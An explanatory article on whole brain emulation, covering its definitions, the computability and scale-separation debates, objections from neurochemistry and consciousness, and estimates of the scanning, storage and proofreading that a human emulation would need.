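# Whole brain emulation as a path to machine intelligence, and whether partial emulations would produce neuromorphic AI first

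## What whole brain emulation, partial emulation and neuromorphic AI are

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a brain in fine detail, building a computer model from the scan, and running the model so that it works by the same internal causes as the original. Science fiction writers usually call this "uploading". Nobody has emulated a human brain. The idea matters to artificial intelligence research because the human brain is generally intelligent, so a faithful working copy would be a generally intelligent machine, even if its builders could not explain how it thought.

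The questions are whether whole brain emulation is possible, when it could be achieved if so, and whether work towards it would lead to neuromorphic AI first. An unfinished emulation project would already have yielded much knowledge about how brains compute, and someone might apply that knowledge to build an AI that uses the brain's methods without copying any brain.

### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

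A neuron is a cell that sends electrical signals. Its branching fibres, the dendrites, collect input from other neurons. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief pulse called a spike down its output fibre, the axon. A neuron's spikes are much alike, so most of the information lies in when and how often they occur. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), human cortical neurons commonly average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, and some reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

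Axons meet other neurons at synapses. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of that effect is the strength of the synapse. Strengths change with use, and learning and memory depend on the lasting changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Hundreds of other substances, called neuromodulators, alter how neurons and synapses respond.

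Modellers turn all this into equations. The simplest spiking model in wide use treats a neuron as a single point that adds up its input, lets the total leak away over time, and emits a spike whenever the total crosses a threshold. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments and track the channels that charged atoms pass through. These models often represent a synapse as a single number, its weight. A model whose weights never change can react but cannot learn, so learning requires further rules for how activity changes the weights. All the rules for how neurons and synapses change state, over timescales from milliseconds (firing) to days (learning), are called update rules.

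The usual estimate for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume. The total is uncertain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced it to a study of four male brains and calculated that a sample of four can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, gave 61 to 73 billion by the same method, and nobody has explained the difference.

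Synapses are a larger problem for emulation than neurons, because there are thousands of them per neuron. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives about 7,000 for the average cortical neuron. Estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The most precise count is 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent, but it covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex.

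A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Biologists published the first nearly complete one in 1986, for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A connectome is not yet a model of the nervous system. Most are made from electron microscope images. These images show which cells connect, but they reveal little about which neurotransmitter a synapse uses or which receptors receive it, and those details help determine what the synapse does.

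### Emulation and simulation

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that most people in the area call the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets a new computer run an old computer's programs by reproducing, step by step, what the old processor and memory did. It doesn't reproduce the underlying electronics, because the programs never depended on them. A simulation, by contrast, only has to match the outward results.

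The roadmap also gives a formal version. Take a system with an internal state *x*, which changes by a rule *f* in response to input *I*, and which produces output *O* by a rule *g*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the original if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same input, it produces the same output within some tolerance. It emulates the original if it also follows the original's internal rule, *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a brain would probably fail this strict test, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system tiny differences at the start grow until the model and the original behave differently. But a living brain is noisy and would not repeat itself exactly either. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a looser standard, which requires the model's errors to stay below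 the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up an answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

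What counts as "the same internal causes" depends on the level of detail. A model might reproduce the firing of every neuron but ignore individual molecules, and experts disagree on the empirical question of whether that is good enough. Zanichelli and colleagues tried to define emulation more precisely with a "minimal brain emulation", a baseline for features such as wiring accuracy, cell-type variety, plasticity and neuromodulation. A model that meets the baseline is a candidate for an emulation, and how closely it matches the animal is measured separately. They also reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 per cent of a brain's neurons, since other writers use the phrase loosely.

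### A working brain or a particular person

Sandberg and Bostrom built up their definitions in steps. A brain emulation models the states and workings of a brain at a fine grain. It becomes a mind emulation if it is detailed and correct enough to produce a mind, conscious experience included. A person emulation is a mind emulation of one particular mind. Their success criteria divide the ground more finely:

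| Level | Achievement | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, 1b | Parts list; complete scan | An inventory of the brain's components and how they interact; a high-resolution 3D scan |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, with an entry for each object in the brain |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic brain-like activity, such as states of sleep and waking |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
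| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a human role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being, in fact, a continuation of the original person |

Level 4 would be enough for machine intelligence. An emulation of a generic human brain that could learn as people do could acquire a language and a profession, even if it resembled nobody who ever lived. An employer would care whether it reached level 6a but wouldn't need to know whether it reached 6b. Copying an individual is harder because the scan would have to capture whatever physical detail stores that person's memories, and a mistake that would leave a generic brain working could still erase them. Someone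 who hopes to survive as an upload also needs level 6c, and whether an emulation reaches that level is as much a philosophical question as an engineering one. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set the sixth level aside.

### What an emulation needs

The roadmap listed three capabilities: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and simulating the model. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording activity, mapping structure, and modelling the brain with a body. They list recording separately because a map of dead tissue leaves much unknown about how the living cells behaved.

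Researchers record neural activity in the living animal. Electrodes in the tissue detect single spikes with millisecond precision, typically from hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Optical methods, which use molecules that glow when a neuron is active, cover far more cells but usually can't distinguish individual spikes. Passive recording shows only correlations, but researchers can also test causes by using light to switch chosen neurons on or off and observing what follows. They use the recordings first to set the model's parameters and later to test its predictions.

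Technicians map a brain after death, and the process destroys it. They fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image them, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from section to section, and people then correct its mistakes, a slow job known as proofreading.

The modeller combines the map with the recordings, runs the resulting model and, ideally, attaches it to a simulated or robotic body. Sensory signals drive the model, its motor signals move the body, and the experimenter compares the behaviour with the animal's. A human emulation might also need a body to keep its mind working normally. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed to evidence that people cut off from sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days.

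### Partial emulation, neuromorphic AI and de novo AI

Researchers will emulate parts of brains long before anyone emulates a whole human brain. In the roadmap, a partial emulation is a complete emulation of a smaller neural system, such as a retina or a circuit in the visual cortex, and it must be based on a scan of a particular brain rather than on typical data for the species. The term can also be used more loosely for a working model of any part or aspect of a brain, such as a region, a cell type or a learning rule. This looser sense is more useful for asking what AI might borrow, because an engineer can use a learning rule without copying the rest of the brain.

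The result would be neuromorphic AI, whose design copies some of the brain's mechanisms without copying a particular brain as a whole. In the roadmap's hypothetical example, engineers simulate the cortex's small-scale circuitry and learning rules efficiently enough for the simulation to serve as a general learning system. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Nick Bostrom described neuromorphic AI as having elements "cribbed from biology" and thought that emulation research would probably contribute to neuromorphic AI before producing even a crude emulation.

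Writers differ on how much of the brain a system must copy to count as neuromorphic AI. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, requires only a few key features of the brain's architecture. The forum LessWrong requires that most of the system's functionality come from the brain, though its makers may understand it no better than they must to run it. This disagreement affects which technology would arrive first. Eth holds that neuromorphic AI demands more conceptual understanding than emulation does, while emulation demands more knowledge of detail. If copying without much understanding could work, as LessWrong's definition allows, neuromorphic AI would demand less conceptual understanding than Eth supposes. Eth also places a model of a generic human brain somewhere between the two categories, so the line between them is not sharp.

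De novo AI is AI that people design and train without copying a brain. Large language models are an example. They somewhat resemble brains because they run on artificial neural networks, whose units began as drastically simplified neurons. But their wiring doesn't come from a brain scan, and their weights come from training to predict text.

Neuromorphic hardware is distinct from neuromorphic AI, whose algorithms can also run on an ordinary computer. The hardware consists of chips that work like networks of spiking neurons, with memory and processing close together and little activity except when a spike arrives. Intel's Loihi 2 is one such chip. In early 2024 Sandia Labs, a US national laboratory, received Hala Point, a machine built from Loihi 2 chips with 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Intel compares that number to an owl's brain but adds that the machine is "not intended for neuroscience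 modeling". An emulation of an owl's brain would need the owl's wiring and update rules as well as the same number of neurons.

### Where the subject came from

The idea predates any technology that might achieve it. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones, and in Arthur C. Clarke's 1956 novel *The City and the Stars*, a computer stores the citizens' minds between lives. Sandberg and Bostrom credit the first careful technical analysis to Ralph Merkle, who predicted in 1989 that a complete analysis of the wiring of something as large as a human brain was "only a few decades away". In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson examined how copyable minds would affect an economy.

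On 26 and 27 May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, brought together Merkle, Hanson and other specialists to work out what would have to happen before whole brain emulation became feasible. They left ethics, personal identity and social effects for later. Sandberg and Bostrom combined a paper they had circulated beforehand with the participants' additions and published the result in 2008, calling it a first draft.

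One of their arguments for taking emulation seriously was that it had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* still makes a similar argument, contrasting emulation's measurable milestones, such as scanning resolution, with ambiguous tests of AI capability. The field has stayed small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

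The roadmap also adopted the writer Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who designs an untested technology should list the assumptions that could make it fail if false, along with experiments to check them. Its first computational assumption is that a computer can compute what a brain does, or at least everything that affects behaviour.

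## The argument that a brain can in principle be run on a computer

If that assumption holds, only a few more steps lead to machine intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), set them out as the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. An emulation of it would be an AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

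Chalmers uses "machine" to mean any complex system whose parts interact according to laws, whether or not anybody built it. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. Chalmers uses "emulate" a little more loosely than the roadmap does, to mean simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

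Biology supports the claim that the brain is a machine, since every other organ appears to be one. Chalmers gives two reasons to think people will be able to emulate it. First, a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation of a machine's microphysics emulates the machine. Second, scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, and he sees no limit to that progress. An emulation would count as AI almost by definition, because it would behave much as a human does and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

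Most of the dispute is therefore about whether a computer can emulate a brain, which depends on whether the brain's physics is computable at all and how much of it a model can leave out.

### Whether a computer can compute what a brain does

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one step at a time, by following fixed rules. The Church–Turing thesis is that such a machine can carry out every effective computation, which is roughly one that a person could complete by following instructions without any insight (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Church-Turing Thesis*).

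The Church–Turing thesis does not establish that a computer can run a brain, though writers on the mind often suppose it does. The thesis is about procedures, and a brain's activity might not amount to following one. Pigliucci (2013), a critic of computational theories of mind, quotes the philosopher Jack Copeland's warning that Turing's results do not entail that a Turing machine can simulate every biological or physical system. It follows only that if neural activity is computation, and if the functions it computes are computable in the ordinary sense, then some Turing machine computes them too, as Piccinini argues in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*.

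Emulation needs a stronger claim, the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical system can compute. Sandberg and Bostrom call this the basis for brain emulation. If a brain computes its next state from its present one, a Turing machine could also compute that state, and so could an ordinary computer with enough time and memory. The thesis is a hypothesis about nature, so it could be false.

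Some critics think that a brain cannot be run on a computer. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, which limits what any formal system of arithmetic can prove, that people surpass every machine. Roger Penrose argued that thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers believes that both arguments fail, but his main reply does not depend on refuting them. Even if Penrose is right, the brain is still a physical mechanism, so engineers could in principle build an artificial system that uses the same quantum processes. This reply supports the conclusion that AI is possible, but not the claim that a brain can run on a computer, because such a system would not be a computer in the usual sense.

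The better reason to doubt Penrose's proposal is that quantum states in the brain seem to break down too quickly to take part in neural computing. They would have to survive for about as long as a neural signal. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that they last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is at least ten orders of magnitude too short. Supporters answer that some mechanism may protect the states for longer. Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence of quantum effects in the brain beyond those of ordinary chemistry.

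A commoner worry is that brains are analogue and computers digital. A continuous quantity can take infinitely many values, and a system that made use of all of them could in theory compute things that no Turing machine can. But that would take extreme precision, and brains are noisy. A number stored in *M* bits has a signal-to-noise ratio of about

20 log₁₀(2^M) ≈ 6M decibels

so a modeller can add bits until the rounding error is smaller than the brain's own noise. In recordings of the electric field in brain tissue, the signal commonly fluctuates by millivolts against background noise of tens of microvolts. That ratio is about a hundred to one, which seven bits would cover. Randomness is no great obstacle either, since a program can add noise from a pseudorandom generator or a physical source.

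Sandberg and Bostrom rated these and other complications informally:

| Feature of the brain | Would an emulation need it? | Difficulty if so |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered neurotransmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Minor |
| Signals that diffuse through the space between cells | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Growth of new neurons and remodelling of old ones | Somewhat likely | Medium |
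| Processing by glia, the brain's other main type of cell | Possible | Minor |
| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Analogue computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| True randomness | Very unlikely | Medium to profound |

These are judgements from 2008, and none of them proves that the brain is computable. The authors said that if attempts at emulation kept failing and nobody could otherwise explain why, the failures would be some evidence that brains compute things that Turing machines cannot.

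### The level below which details stop mattering

If physics is computable, simulating every atom in a brain would be enough to emulate it, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. A practical emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that below some level, the details don't matter to what happens at higher levels.

Some systems can be simulated at a large scale without tracking their small-scale details. A laser's light comes from huge numbers of atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field, yet physicists can accurately simulate how the beam's modes grow and decay without tracking any atoms. Similarly, small differences in current don't matter in a computer as long as each bit still registers as a 0 or a 1. But nobody can predict a turbulent fluid's large-scale motion without simulating its small-scale motion too.

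In the brain, the separation might occur at the synapse, so that a simple rule for changes in synaptic strength could replace the detailed chemistry. It might also occur lower down, where the concentration of a substance matters but the positions of its molecules do not. Most participants in the 2007 workshop expected a usable level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Small events can have large effects. For example, stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it has sensed. Such findings limit how coarse a model can be, but they do not show that no separation exists. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if there were none.

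Robin Hanson, who took part in the workshop, argues in *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011) that a cut-off should exist, and his 2016 book *The Age of Em* repeats the reasoning. A signal processor such as a radio has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. It also has vastly more degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than its signals use, such as when its casing warms up or its atoms jostle. If those variations leaked into the signal, the radio would work badly, so engineers isolate the signal from them. Hanson expects brains to have the same kind of isolation because natural selection shaped them to process signals. A modeller would then need only the variables that carry signals and a good account of how each type of cell transforms them.

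Hanson's first piece of evidence is that by 2011 some 200,000 people were hearing through artificial ears, which simulate almost none of the biology of a real ear. His second is that brains keep working after a knock on the head, or when a drug interferes with the chemicals neurons use to signal. People on moderate doses can still do most jobs. Hanson is interested in emulations that could replace human workers, so one that worked as well as a mildly drugged brain would be good enough for his purposes.

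The artificial ears are weak evidence because, as Lee (2011) pointed out in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, nobody built them by copying an ear. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, so they could design a device to do the ear's job in a different way. Nobody can specify the brain's job in comparable detail. Drug effects are better evidence because drugs act inside the brain, not just on its inputs.

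Evolution can also be used to argue for the opposite conclusion. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta (2026) notes that neurons take a lot of energy and material to build and run, and so expects natural selection to have favoured codes that use as many of a cell's physical properties as possible. A brain whose chemical details made no difference would be wasting capacity. Similarly, a person signalling with one arm conveys one bit if only "up" and "down" count, but many more if the angle counts, limited only by how finely an observer can tell the angles apart. The richer code depends on a peculiarity of arms, though, so it is harder to transfer to anything else. Evolution also tends to build new mechanisms out of existing ones, and Euan McLean argues in *Is the mind a program?* that this entangles levels of organisation that an engineer would have kept apart.

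Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium independent if some formal description accounts for everything the system is known to do and people could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material. Today's neural network models of brain areas are feasible to run, but they leave out the chemistry and reproduce only some of what those areas do. A description that included all the molecular signalling might be complete, but Chirimuuta thinks running it would take far too much computing power.

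This is an objection to the practicality of emulation. Chirimuuta allows that a formal description could map every molecule, and sets aside speculation about future technology. Chirimuuta also concedes that noise limits how many physical properties a cell can exploit, because signals would otherwise interfere with one another and with the cell's upkeep. Hanson expects cells to isolate their signals for the same reason. Exploiting more properties saves energy, but isolating signals makes them more reliable, and general reasoning about evolution cannot show how brains balance the two. Hanson admits that he doesn't know how many variables matter. Researchers can find out by removing detail from a model and checking what it gets wrong. Chirimuuta mentions one such comparison, in which an extremely simplified model of the cortex did surprisingly well against a more detailed one.

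### Chaos and intractable calculations

Lee also argued that small errors would grow. Every model of a neuron simplifies it, and in a model of a whole brain the inaccuracies might compound, as they do in a weather forecast, until the model no longer resembled the original brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard, which requires only that a model's errors stay below the brain's own noise, resolves much of this. Joshua Grass, one of Lee's readers, illustrated the point with a thought experiment in which a brain is kept alive in a jar, a copy of it runs on a computer, and both receive the same input for a year. The copy has predicted the brain if they end up in the same state, and simulated it if they have diverged but both still function normally. Chaos rules out the prediction but not the simulation, just as a weather model that has diverged from the real weather can still produce realistic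 weather.

Errors in the update rules are more troublesome than errors in the starting state. If the noise in each neuron is independent, it tends to cancel out, so the average over 10,000 neurons is a hundred times less noisy than a single neuron. An error shared by all the model neurons doesn't cancel, so it could push the whole network into a state that no healthy brain enters, even if it is smaller than the noise in any single cell. How much shared error a brain can tolerate is an empirical question. Hanson's point about drugs is relevant here too, because a drug changes the behaviour of huge numbers of synapses at once.

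Even if all the parts and laws were known, the calculation might be too hard. Lee's example was protein folding. Predicting the shape of an arbitrary protein belongs to a class of problems, called NP-hard, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and in 2011 he doubted that computers would manage it within our lifetimes. Since 2020, AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, has predicted the shapes of most single proteins accurately, although it learned from known structures and does not simulate the folding. Protein folding is also an imperfect analogy for emulation. NP-hardness describes the worst cases of a search for the best answer, whereas an emulation repeatedly calculates the brain's next state from its present one. For a classical model, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts, connections and time steps. The total may be very large,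 but it does not grow exponentially, as the work in an NP-hard search can.

### Chemistry and memory inside the cell

Most neuroscientists think that lasting memories consist mainly of changes at synapses. A few, including Randy Gallistel, David Glanzman and Sam Gershman, have argued that neurons also store memories internally, for example by changing which genes are active. If so, a model built only from a wiring map would lack those memories, however accurate the map. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes (2023) accepts that human learning happens mainly at synapses, but doubts that a model could ignore storage in the cell nucleus and still behave correctly.

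Byrnes also describes a case in which slow chemistry inside neurons seems to shape behaviour. An animal that eats something and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food in future, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely explanation in 2015. A new taste sets off two molecular processes in neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste, and one lasts until about three hours after it, the other until about eight. A modeller who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds could not make sense of such cells.

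The chemicals inside a cell obey physical laws, so a program can represent them as readily as it can represent a synapse. The objection does change how much a scan must record. It is most serious for copying a particular person, whose memories might be stored partly in molecules that an electron microscope does not reveal. A generic emulation would need only the correct update rules for those molecules.

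Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, uses a broader argument from chemistry, which does not depend on where memories are stored, to dispute the idea that a connectome would be enough to reproduce a mind. A wiring map leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the other neuromodulators, which can silence a whole circuit or change its rhythm. In the worm *C. elegans* they affect every neuron and synapse. Hormones such as testosterone alter behaviour, and drugs can bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations within minutes, probably without changing the wiring. Mandelbaum concludes that the details that matter may lie below the level of the neuron, and an emulation needs more data the lower they lie. He thinks the project would be unfeasible even in the medium to long term if it had to include every molecule.

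The argument is convincing against emulation from wiring alone, but the roadmap never proposed that. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it probably crucial to model all the neuromodulators. They counted more than 200 known ones and expected about 50 more transmitters to be discovered. They considered adding unknown ones a minor problem because these should resemble the known ones, but they called modeling all the interactions quantitatively a sizeable challenge. Mandelbaum and Hanson draw opposite lessons from the effects of drugs, and each is partly right. A drug changes a person's state of mind, so an emulation must include the chemistry that the drug acts on. But people keep most of their abilities over a range of doses, which suggests that the model's chemical values need not be exact.

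### Consciousness and identity

John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could behave exactly like a person and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers disagrees, and holds that duplicating the brain's internal computational structure would duplicate its mind as well. The emulation argument does not depend on who is right. A machine that produced the scientific papers, plans and inventions of an intelligent being would have the same effect on the rest of the world whether or not it felt anything. It also need not be the same person as anyone who was scanned. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise think that an emulation could fill a human job without any strong metaphysical assumption being true. Conscious emulations require the further assumption that different physical systems can have the same mental states, which is called multiple realisability.

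Mandelbaum doubts that intelligence and consciousness can be separated so easily. On one theory of consciousness, which Block defends, feelings depend on the brain's particular biological machinery, so an emulation on a computer would have none. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires, and without desires it might never do anything.

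The worry that an emulation would sit inert is serious for a bare wiring map that omits the chemistry of motivation, but much less serious for an emulation that works. In a living brain, being hungry or curious changes how neurons fire, and the firing moves the muscles. A model that reproduces all those causes and effects will reach for food or ask questions, whether or not it feels anything. If it did nothing, either its makers left out some physical cause, so the emulation failed, or feelings act on the brain in a way that no physical description captures.

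The second possibility is a strong form of dualism, the view that the mind is partly non-physical. If true, it would undermine the claim that the brain is a machine, and Chalmers considers it perhaps the most important remaining objection. He has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence that non-physical processes affect behaviour in a way that nobody could emulate, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

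### Date, order and cost

The phrase "within centuries" rests on what Chalmers called seat-of-the-pants estimates. He gave them in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 articles about his paper, to answer the suggestion that the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 scientists would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings, which other commentators had called essential to intelligence.

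The argument also does not show whether emulation would be the first route to AI. Chalmers acknowledges this and names machine learning and artificial evolution as alternatives. He adds that emulation alone would not obviously lead beyond human intelligence, because making an already accurate copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Faster hardware or changes to the emulated brain might do so.

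The physical Church–Turing thesis sets no limit on how much time or memory the computer may use. Sandberg and Bostrom worked out an extreme case, in which the brain computes with microtubules, protein tubes inside its cells that feature in some quantum theories of mind. A brain has about 10¹⁶ of them. If each held a single quantum bit and all of them worked together, an ordinary computer would need about 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ bits to emulate the brain, which is physically infeasible. If the emulation only has to model spiking neurons or their chemistry, the requirement is large but can be estimated.

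## Estimates of the scanning and computing a human emulation would need

To emulate a human brain at the level of neurons and synapses, engineers would have to scan all of its volume, about 1,200 cubic centimetres, finely enough to follow the thinnest axons. They would then need a computer that could store and run the resulting model. Researchers have estimated both requirements, mostly by scaling up from small tissue samples and simple neuron models.

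### From preserved tissue to a running model

After fixing the brain chemically, technicians cut it into pieces small enough for stains to penetrate and microscopes to image. Slabs about 1 mm thick have worked well so far, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that larger brains are harder to cut into smooth slabs.

The next step is imaging. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30. Microscopists divide the tissue into voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, and usually want each to be 10 to 20 nanometres wide. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives a similar requirement. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details less than about 250 nanometres apart.

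Software then aligns the images and traces the neurons, and proofreaders correct its mistakes. The software can split one neuron into several pieces or merge pieces of different neurons. Even rare mistakes matter, because an axon 1 mm long passes through 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, and a single break in the trace cuts off everything beyond it.

Once modellers have a wiring map, they must give every neuron and synapse its parameters, such as a firing threshold or a connection strength. They can infer some of these from shape; in the mouse's somatosensory cortex, for example, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Other parameters depend on molecules or on how the living cell behaved. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that even a single digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters, and that detailed ones often have millions.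 Fitting them all to data could take a great deal of computing, but Zanichelli and colleagues found the amount too variable to estimate. Their hardware figures cover only running the finished model.

### Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy

For electron microscopy, technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible, and image it layer by layer. Some cut the tissue into thin sections before imaging, while others put the block in the microscope, image its surface, shave off a thin layer and repeat. The fastest machines split their electron beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. They can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the sustained rate at 100 to 200 million, after allowing for downtime and sample changes.

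At 200 million voxels a second, one microscope would need about 80 years to scan a mouse brain of 500 mm³:

500 mm³ ÷ (10 nm)³ = 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels

5 × 10¹⁷ voxels ÷ 2 × 10⁸ voxels per second = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 80 years

Twenty microscopes could scan a brain 1/2,400 the size of a human's in four years, which is 80 microscope-years of work. At the same rate, a human brain would take 192,000 microscope-years, so finishing in five years would require about 38,000 machines. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost about $19 billion to $380 billion before maintenance. Only a handful of facilities in the world own several such machines today.

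The estimated scanning time depends heavily on voxel size. Voxels 20 nanometres wide, at the coarse end of what researchers accept, would cut it eightfold, to 24,000 microscope-years. But they would make the thinnest axons harder to follow, leaving more errors for proofreaders to correct.

Expansion microscopy, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2015, enlarges tissue so that a light microscope can show fine details. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches it evenly in every direction. After a 16-fold expansion, two points originally 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to separate. LICONN, a method published in 2025, used this approach to trace neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as the best electron microscope projects.

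The method's main advantage is that it shows molecules as well as shapes. Technicians can attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins, and one group has imaged more than 20 proteins in the same mouse brain tissue by staining it repeatedly. With LICONN, researchers can tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and find gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells, which are hard to see in electron microscope images.

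LICONN is slower for now. It took 6.5 hours to image about 0.001 mm³, a rate of 1.35 mm³ a year for one microscope running continuously. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 370 microscope-years and a human brain about 890,000. However, LICONN used a standard, fairly cheap microscope. Another expansion system, ExA-SPIM, costs $175,000 to $250,000 and records voxels about 56 times as fast, though its resolution is too coarse for tracing densely packed neurons.

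If engineers could combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution, one microscope would take about 16,000 years to image a human brain. Enough microscopes to finish in one year would cost roughly $3 billion to $4 billion, far less than the electron microscopes. Nobody has built such a machine, and every extra round of staining would add imaging time. The laboratory would also have to be large, since a 16-fold expansion in each direction turns 1.2 litres of brain into about 4,900 litres of gel.

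X-ray microscopy is a third option, and it needs less slicing because X-rays penetrate thick tissue. The SYNAPSE collaboration, which shares about ten X-ray facilities, has scanned 1 mm³ a minute. At that speed it could scan a human brain in a little over two years, but its 300-nanometre voxels are too coarse to show synapses. Other groups have resolved individual synapses with X-rays, but only in small samples.

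Storing the images would be difficult but probably not prohibitive. At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes). The world's storage capacity in 2025 was around 16 zettabytes. Compression software can shrink electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without harming the later tracing. Maximum compression would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes, which a few very large data centres could hold.

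### Barcodes and automated proofreading

Proofreading has been a bigger obstacle than imaging. Correcting the local branches of one mouse pyramidal neuron, among the hardest cells to trace, takes about 40 hours in a large dataset. Experts proofreading a sample of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At 3.5 hours each, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, a year's work for 150 million people. Many of those neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that might take less time, but proofreading the whole brain by hand would still be impractical.

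E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by giving each one a "barcode", a random combination of proteins that its neighbours are unlikely to share. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes the system, called PRISM. Viruses carry the genes for 18 distinguishable proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes some of them and not others, which allows up to 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. After expanding the tissue, technicians stain for the proteins a few at a time and read the combination at each point.

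The barcode appears throughout the cell, so software can match two fragments of an axon even if the tissue between them is damaged or missing. In a test on about 0.01 mm³ of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with single-colour images, and software could rejoin fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

Barcodes can be useful even when neurons share them. Twenty-five proteins would give about 34 million combinations for 80 billion human neurons, so roughly 2,400 neurons would share each one. Confusion is most likely when two connected neurons have the same barcode. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that this would affect about 10 million neurons, or roughly 0.01% of the total, and their positions would help to separate many of those.

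Getting the barcodes into the cells is harder. The best viruses that can be injected into the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells, and some cells make much more of the proteins than others. The neurons must also be alive to make the proteins. A mouse can receive the viruses weeks before its brain is scanned, but a person would need an experimental gene treatment of the entire brain while still alive.

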